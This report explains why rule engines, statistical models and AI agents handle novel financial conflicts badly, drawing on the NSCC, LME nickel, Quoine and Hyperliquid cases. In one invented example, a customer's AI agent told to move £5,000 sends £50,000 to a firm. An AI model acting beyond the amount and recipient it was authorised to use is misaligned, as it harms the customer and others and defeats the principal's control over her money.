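# Limits of automated decision-making for novel conflicts in banking and finance

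## Which financial decisions are automated, and what makes a conflict novel?

Banks, exchanges and payment firms face more decisions each day than their staff could make individually, such as whether to release a payment, refund a disputed purchase, lend to an applicant, or demand more collateral from a trader whose position has lost value (a margin call). They leave many of these decisions to automated decision systems, meaning software that decides a case, or in practice settles it, using written rules, a statistical model, a language model or a mix of these. Such a system treats a new case like earlier ones or applies a rule written with earlier cases in mind. This works for most cases but works badly for a novel conflict, which is a dispute that no existing rule or past case settles, in which the parties have competing legitimate claims and every option harms someone.

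### An ordinary card dispute

Suppose a man buys a coat online for £80 and it never arrives. He complains to the bank that issued his card, known as the issuer. The shop's payment bank is known as the acquirer. A card network, here Visa, connects the two banks, and its rules bind both.

According to Visa's June 2024 guidelines for merchants, the issuer may ask the cardholder for a detailed explanation, and then has to determine whether a dispute right exists. If one does, the issuer files the complaint under a reason code, which Visa calls a dispute condition. The guidelines list 23 conditions still in force, in four categories: fraud, authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes. The missing coat falls under 13.1, merchandise or services not received. The code would be 10.4 if a thief had used the man's card number online, or 12.6 if the shop had charged him twice.

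The code largely determines which evidence counts. In an online fraud dispute, the acquirer can respond if an address check at the time of sale returned "Y" for a match, the billing and shipping addresses were the same, and the merchant holds signed proof of delivery. It can also respond if the merchant sent the card's security code for checking, the issuer returned "N" for no match, and the issuer approved the sale anyway. Neither case requires anyone to judge who was honest, and a one-letter code recorded at the time of sale can determine whether the merchant has a defense.

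The shop can accept the dispute and pay, or reject it and send documents through its acquirer. Each step has a time limit, and the shop can lose the case by replying late. If the shop cannot resolve the dispute, it bears the loss, but the acquirer must cover the loss if the shop's account is empty.

The next steps depend on the dispute's category. Valitor, an acquirer, describes an allocation path for fraud and authorisation disputes and a collaboration path for processing errors and consumer disputes. On the allocation path, software makes the first decision. When Visa (2016) announced the design, it promised "an automated dispute decision based on the Visa rules", to which acquirers and merchants could respond only under certain conditions, such as having compelling evidence or having already paid a credit. Pre-arbitration follows, with 30 days for each side, then a 10-day window for arbitration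 and a final ruling from Visa. The dispute over the coat follows the collaboration path, where the two banks exchange positions first. ServiceNow's *Collaboration workflow* shows that the acquirer may accept part of the claim. If the banks still disagree, Visa adjudicates, and either bank can appeal if it meets Visa's conditions.

Firms want software here because there are so many disputes. Visa processed 106 million in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, and now sells or is piloting AI tools for nearly every stage (Visa, 2026). These tools summarize the merchant's documents, draft responses and predict who will win. The dispute over the coat might therefore pass through written rules, a statistical model and a language model before any person looks at it closely. But the task at intake is still to work out which of 23 known situations it matches.

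### Rule engines, models and agents

A rule engine takes in the fields of a record, such as a code, a date, an amount or a "Y", and returns the outcome its authors wrote for that combination. If they wrote none, the engine applies a default or queues the case for staff.

A statistical model takes in the features of a case and returns a number or a label. Developers fit it to past cases with known outcomes, such as payments that later proved fraudulent. In *The Next Wave Arrives*, a market scan by the nonprofit FinRegLab, Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) write that the models banks use for fraud screening and credit perform narrow tasks, give the same output for the same input, and don't change until developers update them with newer data. To act on a fraud score, someone at the bank has to choose a threshold, say 0.9, above which the bank holds the payment.

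Language models generate text by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers on different days. Quick and colleagues found that, partly for this reason, many financial firms first introduced them as "copilots" that draft and suggest while an employee takes the final action.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out actions, such as payments, towards a goal. It takes in the goal ("keep my bills paid and put the rest in savings") and any information it finds as it works. It breaks the goal into steps, calls other software to look up a balance or move funds, reads the result and continues. Quick and colleagues warn that testing each component of such a system separately may not fully show how the agents will interact or respond to outside events.

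A rule engine or a scoring model can return only outcomes that somebody listed beforehand, so a case that fits none of them gets the nearest one. An agent can do something that nobody listed, which gives it more options in an unfamiliar dispute but also makes agents a source of such disputes.

### How much runs without a person's approval

The most useful recent figures come from a regulators' survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. The questions about agents went to the 105 firms that completed the full survey, of which 80% had deployed agents. Firms could report several degrees of autonomy:

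| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that people take | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% of participating firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the results describe only these firms, not the whole sector, and that the rise from 75% using AI in 2024 should be interpreted cautiously because the respondents and the questions changed.

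The 2% is a share of firms, not of financial decisions made without approval, and a single firm may decide millions of cases. The 46% of firms whose agents act within predefined rules presumably do not have an employee sign off every action. The survey is about AI, so it may leave out older rule engines, such as one that rejects a dispute because of a one-letter code. The 2024 edition counted AI use cases instead of firms. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making, that 24% of those were semi-autonomous, and that 2% of use cases were fully autonomous. The two 2% figures have different denominators, so they do not show that autonomy stayed the same between the editions.

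*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 81% of financial firms worldwide were adopting AI at some level and 52% were adopting agents, though more than half of those adopting agents were only piloting them. The most common uses in risk and compliance were fraud detection (57%) and credit risk modelling (54%). *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes banks as more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions in front-office functions, partly because they find the systems hard to explain.

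Some surveys give much higher numbers than the regulators' 2%. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, as CIO Dive reported. Most of the gap probably comes from how "autonomy" is defined. The UK figures would also look high if agents that act within fixed rules counted as autonomous. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) summarises a survey of 300 banking leaders for the software companies SAS and Microsoft, in which 76% of banks expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. This figure is a forecast, and the survey's sponsors sell software for making such decisions.

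NatWest told Reuters that it was testing AI agents to investigate and analyse customers' complaints (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025).

### What makes a conflict novel

A case counts as a novel conflict only if no rule or precedent governs it, the parties have legitimate but competing claims, and every option open to the decision-maker harms someone.

"Harm" here means a loss to someone with a legitimate claim to be spared it. Somebody loses in an ordinary dispute too. The shop that never sent the coat is £80 worse off after the refund, but it had no good claim to the money.

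Many cases are difficult for a disputes department without being novel in this sense. Some are rare. A bank may seldom see a card purchase processed in the wrong currency, but condition 12.3 covers it, although a statistical model may still get a rare case wrong because it had too few examples to learn from. Others are complex. If a travel company cancels 400 bookings, some of them partly refunded and in several currencies, the bank may need weeks to process the disputes, but it is applying known rules to each one. Others are badly documented. If the shop has lost its delivery records, nobody may ever learn what happened to the coat, but Visa's rules already place that uncertainty on the merchant. More staff, more computing or better records would deal with all of these cases, but not with a novel conflict, where the facts can be complete and undisputed and the bank still has no settled answer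 to who should bear the loss.

A conflict is not novel just because one firm's software has no code for it. If the law or settled industry practice already answers the question, the software is incomplete and someone should add a code.

Whether a conflict is novel depends on when the decision is made. A court that has to decide a dispute will always find a rule for it, but the bank usually has to act long before a court does. Once a court or an ombudsman has ruled and the bank has taken note, the next case of the same kind has a precedent and is no longer novel.

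### The £50,000 payment

In the opinion piece *Banks want AI to manage your money*, Dunham, a consumer lawyer, imagines an assistant that has permission to transfer £5,000 but transfers £50,000 instead. The following invented case adds a firm, wages and a house to that example.

A customer tells her AI agent to move £5,000 to savings, but the agent sends £50,000 to a small firm. The firm, acting in good faith, spends £30,000 of it on wages. The customer needs the money for a house purchase on Friday. She reports the payment to her bank, whose system offers two codes, "authorised" and "unauthorised".

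Safeguards would stop many payments like this one. Quick and colleagues note that OpenAI trained its 2025 ChatGPT Agent to refuse bank transfers. Still, the FCA has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an AI agent, and what liabilities would follow if they did, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The agent in the example belongs to the customer, so the 9% figure above, which covers agents that financial firms themselves deploy, is of little use in estimating how often such a case might arise.

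Neither code fits. The payment isn't clearly "unauthorised", because the customer gave the agent access to her account and told it to move money, but it isn't clearly "authorised" either, because she never chose this sum or this recipient. Dunham writes that whether UK payment law would treat it as authorised could depend on the permissions she gave, how the payment was authenticated and what exactly went wrong. Older law on mistaken payments is relevant to what the firm may have to give back, but it does not settle who should be short of money on Friday. In this example, the bank has also never handled a case like it.

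The claims compete, and each has some merit. The customer wants back money she never meant to send. The firm accepted the payment honestly and paid most of it to employees as wages they had earned. The bank carried out an instruction that came through access its customer had granted, and it can reasonably object to paying for a mistake by software it neither built nor chose.

Then there are the things the bank could do:

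| Option | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|
| Let the payment stand | The customer is £50,000 short on Friday and may lose the house |
| Refund her from the bank's own funds | The bank loses up to £50,000, less whatever it recovers later |
| Take back the full £50,000 from the firm | The firm has to find the £30,000 that it has already paid out |
| Return only the unspent £20,000 | The customer is still £30,000 short on Friday |
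| Freeze the £20,000 and investigate into next week | The customer misses Friday with nothing back, and the firm cannot use the frozen money |

Refunding the customer from the bank's own funds may well be right, because the bank can best afford the loss. But the bank is still deciding who should bear a loss, and if it pays once, the next customer with a faulty agent will ask for the same. Someone has to weigh that, and coding the case as "unauthorised" would trigger the refund without anyone doing so.

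## What has happened when a financial system met a case its rules did not cover?

The £50,000 payment is invented, but real firms have faced the same kind of choice with far more money at stake. It happened at a US clearing house in 2021, at a London metals exchange in 2022, and at two cryptocurrency exchanges in 2017 and 2025. Each time, software applied a rule as written, the result threatened someone with a very large loss, and people intervened to change the result.

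### NSCC and Robinhood, January 2021

In 2021, a US share trade took two days to settle, and either side's broker could fail in the meantime. The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) stands between the brokers and completes the trade if one of them fails. To cover the cost, it collects a deposit from each broker every day, and a formula sets the amount.

In January 2021 small investors, encouraged by social media posts, bought huge numbers of shares in the video game retailer GameStop and the cinema chain AMC. Many of them used Robinhood, a broker with a commission-free trading app. The House Financial Services Committee (2022) spent about 18 months reconstructing what followed. At 5:11 a.m. on 28 January, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) sent Robinhood an automated notice setting its required deposit at about $3.7 billion. Robinhood had already deposited about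 $700 million, so it owed another $3 billion by 10 a.m.

Two charges made up most of the total. About $1.3 billion was a value-at-risk charge, which covers what NSCC might lose on a broker's unsettled trades if the broker failed. Another $2.2 billion was an "excess capital premium", which NSCC adds when a broker's trades are too risky for the capital it holds, to discourage brokers from getting into that position. The premium rises steeply as the gap between risk and capital widens. Robinhood had not planned for the premium.

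Robinhood could not pay. When a broker misses the deadline, NSCC can stop clearing its trades and take over and sell its portfolio, as it did with Lehman Brothers in 2008. If the sale doesn't cover the losses, the other member firms may have to. Five other firms also faced the premium that morning, and the total for all six was $9.7 billion. NSCC had designed the premium to make defaults less likely, but its officials told the committee that several of the firms might have failed to pay at once.

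Robinhood's staff at first couldn't reach NSCC. Robinhood's chief legal officer then called a former law firm colleague who was a lawyer at DTCC, NSCC's parent company, and asked him to take the matter to the risk department. By about 8:15, DTCC was ready to cut the premium to less than $900 million. At 9:11, 19 minutes before the market opened, a new notice cut it to zero. DTCC refused to negotiate over the value-at-risk charge, and Robinhood wired the remaining $734 million.

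A personal favour is an unlikely explanation for the waiver, although the phone call between old colleagues looks bad. DTCC waived the premium for all six firms, and only two had asked for relief. Mid-level risk staff recommended the waiver. Timothy Cuddihy, the executive responsible, had the authority to grant it alone but first consulted the group's chief risk officer and a management committee. According to Robinhood's executives, nobody at NSCC ever explained the reasons to them in detail.

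The six firms never had to pay the $9.7 billion, but other people bore costs. Early that morning, before the waiver, Robinhood had decided to let its customers sell several of the most volatile stocks but not buy them. Its customers' GameStop shares fell in value from a peak of $2.6 billion before the restrictions to $1.2 billion the next day, and their AMC shares fell from $1.3 billion to $411 million. These figures overstate the harm, because some customers will have sold at a profit and the prices might have dropped anyway. NSCC's other members also took on a risk, since they might have had to share the losses if Robinhood had failed with a smaller deposit in place.

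Congress produced the most detailed review of the waiver. Committee staff accepted that NSCC's rules allowed the waiver, but found that they gave only limited guidance on when to grant one. NSCC had calculated the premium 307 times between January 2019 and February 2021. It applied the premium in full 78% of the time, reduced it 10% of the time and dropped it 12% of the time, and it was more likely to grant a waiver when the sums were large. The committee called this a moral hazard, meaning that brokers may take more risk if they expect NSCC to excuse them when it goes wrong. It quoted a Robinhood executive who had written "we are to(o) big for (the NSCC) to actually shut us down". The committee recommended written criteria for waivers, with review by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.

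Bloomberg Law's *Meme-Stock Probe Finds Robinhood Woes Were Worse Than It Let On* (2022) describes the report as the work of the committee's leading Democrats. Robinhood responded that the report contained "nothing new" and that the firm had acted responsibly, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary. But the count of 307 charges came from DTCC's own records, and it is the most useful evidence in the report. It also shows that the waiver was less novel than it seemed to the people on the phone that morning. NSCC had already done much the same in the market turmoil of March 2020, but the rulebook had no test for when to grant a waiver.

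### The London Metal Exchange, March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) guarded against sudden price moves with automatic "price bands", which rejected any order priced too far from the current market. If the price was intentional, the trader could contact the exchange's operations team, who would let the order through.

On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the price of nickel for delivery in three months rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to about $50,000. Senior managers in London discussed capping the price or suspending trading, and decided to wait. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) reports that a junior team in Hong Kong ran the market overnight without being told how worried the managers were. The team saw the price bands rejecting orders and heard from traders who wanted those orders accepted. They had been taught that their job was to let genuine trades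 through, so at 4:49 a.m. London time they switched the bands off. In the next 80 minutes the price rose from $60,000 to $101,365.

The team's routine email alerts went to mailboxes that nobody monitored at night. A board member woke at about 5:30 and saw the price on his phone. The managers who dealt with the crisis that morning didn't learn until about 9 March that the bands had been off.

The next automated step was the margin calculation. The exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, has to collect collateral that keeps pace with market prices. At 7:24 its head of market risk circulated a spreadsheet showing $19.75 billion in extra collateral due by 9 a.m., based on a price of about $80,000.

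The Court of Appeal's *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024) explains why the exchange was afraid to make that call. The exchange expected at least five member firms to default and thought four more were at risk. In modern times it had never had more than one default at a time. Many of the firms in trouble had sold nickel that they did not own and would have to buy. If they defaulted, LME Clear would have to buy it in their place, which would push the price up further, increase everyone else's margin calls and cause more defaults. LME Clear's chief executive, Adrian Farnham, said one might call this a "death spiral".

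The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15. At 9:00 Farnham met remotely with Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, and at least 23 other executives for 52 minutes to decide what to do about the trades made since midnight. They could let the trades stand and demand collateral at the new prices, which meant the $19.75 billion call. They could let the trades stand but calculate collateral from the previous day's closing price. This would have required only about $570 million more, but Farnham thought it would leave LME Clear without enough collateral and that some firms might still default. They could also adjust the prices, which would bind people to deals they had never agreed to, or cancel the trades.

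Nobody at the meeting could identify when trading had stopped being orderly, so Chamberlain cancelled every nickel trade made after the close on 7 March, the last point he trusted. Even a trader who had sold at 1:05 a.m., before the worst of the rise, lost the sale.

Stephenson Harwood's *London Metal Exchange wins High Court ruling over cancelled nickel trades* puts the value of the cancelled trades at about $12 billion. Elliott, a US hedge fund that had positioned itself for a rise in nickel prices, said the decision cost it about $456 million in net profit. The trading firm Jane Street put its loss at around $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. The cancellation released the people on the other side of those trades, who had bought at extreme prices, so in effect the exchange spared them at the expense of traders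 who had been right about the price. A later investigation linked the price spike to large short positions, including one held by the Chinese metals group Tsingshan.

Elliott and Jane Street sued the exchange, but the High Court dismissed both claims in *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2023). The Court of Appeal unanimously rejected Elliott's appeal, according to City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024). The exchange's rules let it cancel trades where it "considers it appropriate", and legislation required it to have such a power for exceptional cases. Elliott argued that the exchange could use the power only under a published policy. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and Lord Justice Males added that exceptional circumstances are hard to define in advance and that trying to do so may even be undesirable.

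Elliott also complained that nobody had asked for its views, although other traders had phoned Chamberlain that morning and at least one had urged cancellation. The High Court held that the urgency excused the lack of consultation and that consultation would have made no difference. Elliott's other main argument was that the exchange should have let the trades stand and used the previous day's price for collateral. The exchange did make a margin call at that price on 8 March, and every firm paid, which lends the argument a little support. But the exchange had already cancelled the trades by then, so nobody knows whether the firms could have paid if the trades had stood.

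The judges considered whether the exchange had acted lawfully, and they gave its specialists some latitude on market questions. Neither they nor the FCA decided whether cancelling was the best choice. In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9,245,900 for weaknesses in its controls going back to January 2018. It was the regulator's first enforcement action against a UK investment exchange. The FCA criticised the LME for failing to train overnight staff to recognise a disorderly market, and for never telling them to consult a senior manager before switching off the bands. The LME accepted the findings and, in a statement published in Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*, acknowledged that the price had risen faster than it otherwise would have.

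The judgments and the fine are compatible because Chamberlain was entitled to cancel the trades, but the exchange had partly caused the emergency. The bands were a crude rule, but keeping them on would at least have slowed the price movement while somebody woke the managers. Junior staff used their discretion to remove the bands at 4:49, and senior staff then needed much broader discretion to deal with the consequences.

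### Quoine v B2C2, April 2017

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market maker, using a program that continually posted offers to buy and sell. On 19 April 2017 the program stopped posting new offers because Quoine had changed some passwords and forgotten to update the program's access to outside prices. Using the few orders that remained, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade were short of collateral. It began closing their positions by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at the best price available.

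Maxime Boonen, a director of the market maker B2C2, wrote a fallback price into its trading program. When the program had too few orders to work out a market price, it offered ether at about 10 bitcoin each, although the going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for roughly 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the going rate.

If the trades had stood, two customers would have paid around 250 times the market price because of Quoine's password error, and Quoine could expect to bear whatever they couldn't pay. Its chief technology officer found the trades the next day, and the company reversed all of them. This moved the loss to B2C2, which had to give up its bitcoin. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. A document on Quoine's website let it cancel trades at an "aberrant" price, but the courts found that this document had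 never become part of its contract with B2C2.

B2C2 sued and won in 2019. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the contract claim by four judges to one, although it overturned a separate finding that Quoine had breached a trust. Quoine therefore bore the loss as damages.

Quoine relied on the defence of mistake, which allows a court to set a contract aside if one side was mistaken about an important term and the other side knew it. But two computer programs had made these contracts while no person at B2C2 was watching, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

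The majority reasoned that the programs were deterministic, so the same inputs always gave the same output, and that neither program could know or believe anything. They therefore asked what Boonen, who had written B2C2's program, knew or believed between the time he wrote it and the time of the trades. In particular, they asked whether he had foreseen that somebody would pay 10 bitcoin only by mistake, and had set the price to profit from that. The trial judge had found that he hadn't, and the majority saw no reason to disturb this finding. They also held that the mistake wasn't about a term of the contract. The customers had agreed to trade at whatever price the platform produced, and were wrong only in assuming that the platform would be working normally.

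Lord Mance, a retired British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He thought the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He would have allowed the reversal because such a trader, seeing a price 250 times the market rate, would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

A programmer writes the code before the unusual case arises, so under the majority's test B2C2 could keep a windfall that nobody had planned for. Under Lord Mance's test it could not, but traders could then be less sure that a completed trade was final. The majority's reasoning also depends on the program being deterministic, so it is much harder to apply to an AI agent, whose developer may have no idea what it will offer in a given situation. The trial judge noticed this difficulty and left it for a later case.

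### Hyperliquid and the JELLY token, March 2025

Hyperliquid is a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on its own blockchain. Its customers trade perpetual futures, which are bets on a token's price with no expiry date, usually made with borrowed money. When a customer's collateral runs low, software closes the bet. If the market can't absorb it, a shared vault takes it over. Other customers fund the vault in return for a share of the profits. Most of the public figures on the JELLY episode come from Hyperliquid's own announcement and from blockchain analysts, so they are less reliable than those for the earlier cases.

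On 26 March 2025 a trader used one account to bet about $4 million that JELLY, a thinly traded token, would fall, and used others to bet that it would rise. The trader then withdrew collateral from the first account. As programmed, the software closed the losing bet and passed it to the vault. Buyers pushed the token to several times its earlier price, and the vault soon had a paper loss of more than $10 million.

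A bet against a rising price can lose an unlimited amount. If the software had continued, the vault's depositors could have lost far more, and much of that money could have gone to the person who appeared to have planned the scheme.

The exchange's validators, who operate the computers that confirm its transactions, voted to remove JELLY from the exchange. The exchange settled all open bets at $0.0095, close to the price at which the trader had first bet against the token and well below its market price by then. The vault finished the day with a profit of about $700,000.

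Anyone who had bet on a rise lost their gains, even if they had no part in the scheme. The Hyper Foundation, which supports the exchange, promised to compensate everyone except the accounts it had flagged as suspicious, so it also decided who counted as innocent. Critics objected that there were few validators and that the foundation had great influence over them. There seems to be no court judgment or regulator's ruling on the settlement. Hyperliquid later changed its rules to limit how much of the vault's money such a bet could put at risk, and moved votes on removing a token onto the blockchain, where anyone can see them.

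### Where the losses went

| Case | What the software produced | What people decided | Who lost by the decision | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCC, 2021 | A $3.7 billion deposit requirement for Robinhood | Waive one charge for six firms | Other members, who carried more risk | Congress found the waiver permitted but the criteria too vague |
| LME, 2022 | Extra margin of $19.75 billion | Cancel about eight hours of trades | Traders with profits, such as Elliott | Courts upheld the decision; the FCA fined the exchange for its controls |
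| Quoine, 2017 | 13 trades at about 250 times the market price | Reverse the trades | B2C2, until it won in court | Court found a breach of contract |
| Hyperliquid, 2025 | A growing loss for the shared vault | Remove the token and settle below market price | Traders who had bet on a rise, less any compensation | No known ruling |

NSCC's waiver probably prevented losses, because forced sales by several failing brokers would have hurt people on every side. The waiver also took no money from anyone that day. The LME's decision may have prevented a chain of defaults, but it certainly moved hundreds of millions of dollars from one group of traders to another. At Quoine and Hyperliquid, the operator's intervention did little except decide who would get a fixed amount of money.

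The operators also had something to gain. Quoine's reversal spared it from paying for its own password error. At Hyperliquid, the decision rescued a vault the exchange depended on. LME Clear would have been exposed if its members had defaulted. However, the High Court rejected the claim that the LME had acted to favour one group of traders and found that it had acted for the market as a whole. NSCC's own position was also at risk, but it gave the same relief to every firm in the same situation, which is some protection against favouritism.

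In the two cases that reached a court, the result depended largely on what the parties had agreed beforehand. The LME, whose rules gave it a broad power to cancel trades, won against Elliott, while Quoine, which had promised that trades were final, lost to B2C2. Yet Quoine's reversal was arguably the fairer of the two, because B2C2 had sold ether at an absurd price due to a fault at the exchange, whereas Elliott had made a correct forecast and traded on it at prices others were willing to pay. The results are therefore hard to explain as courts choosing the most reasonable outcome.

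### Enforce the rule or intervene?

The first argument for enforcing the rule is that people relied on it. A firm that sells nickel on one exchange may have bought it on another to balance the risk. If the first exchange cancels the sale, the firm is left with the purchase and a falling price. After its defeat in the High Court, Elliott told The Independent that the judgment raised fundamental questions for anyone trading on UK exchanges. Elliott had an obvious interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable, because a trader can't put a price on a power that an exchange may use whenever it thinks a situation is exceptional.

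Enforcement also encourages firms to prepare. Robinhood didn't plan for the charge, even though its formula was public. If NSCC were known for always collecting, more brokers would presumably keep enough capital to pay. A fixed rule also takes the decision away from people who stand to gain from it, which would have mattered most at Quoine and Hyperliquid.

The case for intervention is that a rule can defeat its own purpose when circumstances change enough. NSCC's premium exists to keep the clearing system safe, but collecting it in full on 28 January 2021 might have caused several members to fail at once. Elliott itself never argued that the LME should have made the $19.75 billion margin call. It wanted the LME to intervene differently, by letting its trades stand and relaxing the collateral rule. At Hyperliquid, strict enforcement would probably have rewarded someone for gaming the software.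 Enforcing a rule also leaves some parties worse off, and the fact that a formula produced the result gives them no more reason to accept it.

Much of the dispute is about whether a firm can write its exceptions in advance. The House Financial Services Committee thought that NSCC could and should, partly because clear criteria would stop brokers from counting on a waiver. Lord Justice Males doubted that anyone could usefully define an exceptional market. Both can be right, because NSCC could have worked out a policy from its records of years of waivers, while the LME had never seen anything like 8 March. The LME could still have settled some things beforehand, such as who must be woken before anyone turns off the price bands. Who should hold this discretion is a larger question (see How should authority and responsibility be divided between people and systems?).

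Four well-known cases can't show how often intervention or enforcement is right. They are well known because the sums were enormous and somebody complained. Nobody writes a report when a clearing house enforces a harsh rule and the broker finds the money, or when a small waiver harms no one. NSCC's 307 charges are the nearest thing here to a complete count, and NSCC applied most of them. But it tended to waive the largest, so its records provide little evidence of what happens when a clearing house insists on collecting in a crisis. The defaults that NSCC and the LME feared never happened, and the estimates of their size come from the people who decided to prevent them.

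## Why does experience of past cases fail on a case without precedent?

In all four episodes, the software ran as programmed in conditions that its developers had not planned for. Rule engines, statistical models and language models all have trouble with cases without precedent, but for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help another.

### Why rules have gaps

Writing a rule for every dispute a bank might face would usually be a waste of effort, for reasons the legal economist Louis Kaplow explained in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In his terms, a rule settles the content of the law in advance ("do not drive above 55 miles an hour"), while a standard leaves it to whoever judges the case afterwards ("do not drive at an excessive speed"). A rule takes more work at the start, but that work is done only once, whereas a standard takes more work in each case. Rules therefore make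 sense for things that happen often, and standards for things that are rare or vary a great deal.

Suppose a new dispute code costs a bank £20,000 to research, write and test, and having an employee judge one case by hand costs £200. The code pays for itself after 100 cases. If the bank expects a certain kind of dispute once in ten years, a code for it will never pay for itself, and there may be thousands of such kinds. Even a careful bank will therefore have gaps in its rules. This calculation omits one advantage of rules that Kaplow counted, that people can find out what a rule requires before they act. Elliott could not do this with the LME's power to cancel trades whenever the exchange "considers it appropriate".

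That power is a standard, and a rule engine can't apply a standard directly. Someone has to turn "appropriate" into a number, such as the largest price change allowed in an hour, and the result is another rule with its own gaps.

Language models could make codes cheaper to draft, and banks would presumably write more of them. But drafting is only part of the £20,000 cost, because somebody still has to think of the situation and decide who should lose money in it.

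Other gaps come from assumptions that nobody regarded as rules. On 20 April 2020, the main US crude oil futures contract for May delivery settled at minus $37.63 a barrel, meaning that holders were paying others to take it. The pandemic had cut demand, storage was nearly full, and anyone still holding the contract when it expired the next day would have to take delivery of oil. The trading system at Interactive Brokers, a large US broker, could not handle prices below zero, so its customers could not enter orders at those prices while their losses grew. In 2021 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined the broker $1.75 million for failures of supervision and ordered about $82.6 million in restitution, although the broker had already compensated the customers.

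The negative price was unprecedented for US crude futures, but the broker had some warning. CME Group, which owns the exchange, told firms on 8 April that prices might go negative, and a week later it offered them a system for testing their software. Electricity prices had been dipping below zero for years. The exchange's rules also made clear what the contract was worth, so the problem was incomplete software, which programmers could fix, rather than a novel conflict.

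### What a statistical model does where it has no data

Developers usually fit a statistical model by choosing the function *f* that makes its average error on past cases as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *x* is what the bank recorded about a past case, *y* is how that case turned out, and *L* is the penalty for predicting the outcome wrongly. Every term in the sum comes from one of the *n* past cases, so two models that give the same answers on all of those cases get the same score, even if their answers differ completely on a case unlike any of them.

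Suppose a bank's fraud model has learned from payments of up to £10,000 and must now score one of £50,000. A straight-line formula in which risk rises with the amount would extend the line and return a very high score. A decision tree, which sorts payments into groups through yes-or-no questions, would put the payment in the same group as the largest ones in its records, perhaps everything above £8,000, and return that group's usual score. The two models might fit the records equally well, yet one would block the payment and the other might release it. The difference would come from the developer's choice of method, which probably had nothing to do with payments of this size.

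A few unusual cases in the records are of limited help, because the developer is minimising the model's average error. If 150 disputes out of 100,000 are one of a kind, a model can get every one of them wrong and still be 99.85% accurate.

Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is now applied to. This can happen in two ways. Sometimes the kind of case changes. For example, a lender that built its model on salaried employees starts to receive applications from people who deliver food through an app. The model has little data on such applicants, but there is a fact about which of them will repay, and the lender can learn it by collecting more data.

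A rule change can alter the correct decision even when new cases look the same as old ones. Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. Before then, many firms followed a voluntary code and rejected a good share of such claims. Claims from 6 and 8 October could therefore have identical features but different correct outcomes. A model trained on the earlier decisions would keep rejecting claims that firms must now reimburse, and more data from before the change would only make it more confident. Software that flags unusual cases would also miss the problem, because the new claims look like the old ones.

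The £50,000 payment is harder than either of these. It is unlike past payments because an AI agent chose the amount. Collecting more data about it would not reveal the correct *y*, because nobody has yet settled what the correct outcome is. If the bank trained the model on whatever its staff decided, the model would reproduce their decision whether or not it was right.

### Estimating how often something new will turn up

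A bank can use its own records to estimate how often it will meet an unfamiliar type of case. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The bank counts the types that appear exactly once in its records, and divides by the total number of cases:

$$P(\text{next case is of an unseen type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

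To see why this works, suppose that one of the *N* cases, picked at random, had arrived last. It would have been new to the bank only if its type appears exactly once in the records. There are *N*₁ such cases, so the chance of picking one is *N*₁ divided by *N*. If the next case comes from the same source as the others, its chance of being new is about the same.

Suppose the bank has sorted 100,000 disputes into types, and 150 of the types contain a single dispute. The estimated share of future disputes that will belong to types missing from its records is 150 divided by 100,000, or 0.15%. If the bank handles 2 million disputes next year, that is about 3,000 disputes. Some of them will share a type, so there will be fewer than 3,000 new types. Many won't be novel conflicts either, because the law or a contract already settles them. But even if only one in ten of the 3,000 is a novel conflict,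 the bank will face about 300 in a year, or more than one every working day.

The estimate depends on how finely the bank sorts its disputes. If its software files each dispute under one of Visa's 23 conditions, probably no type will appear only once, and the estimate will be zero however strange the disputes were. To use the method, a bank needs records that preserve the differences between cases, and a rule engine tends to discard those differences.

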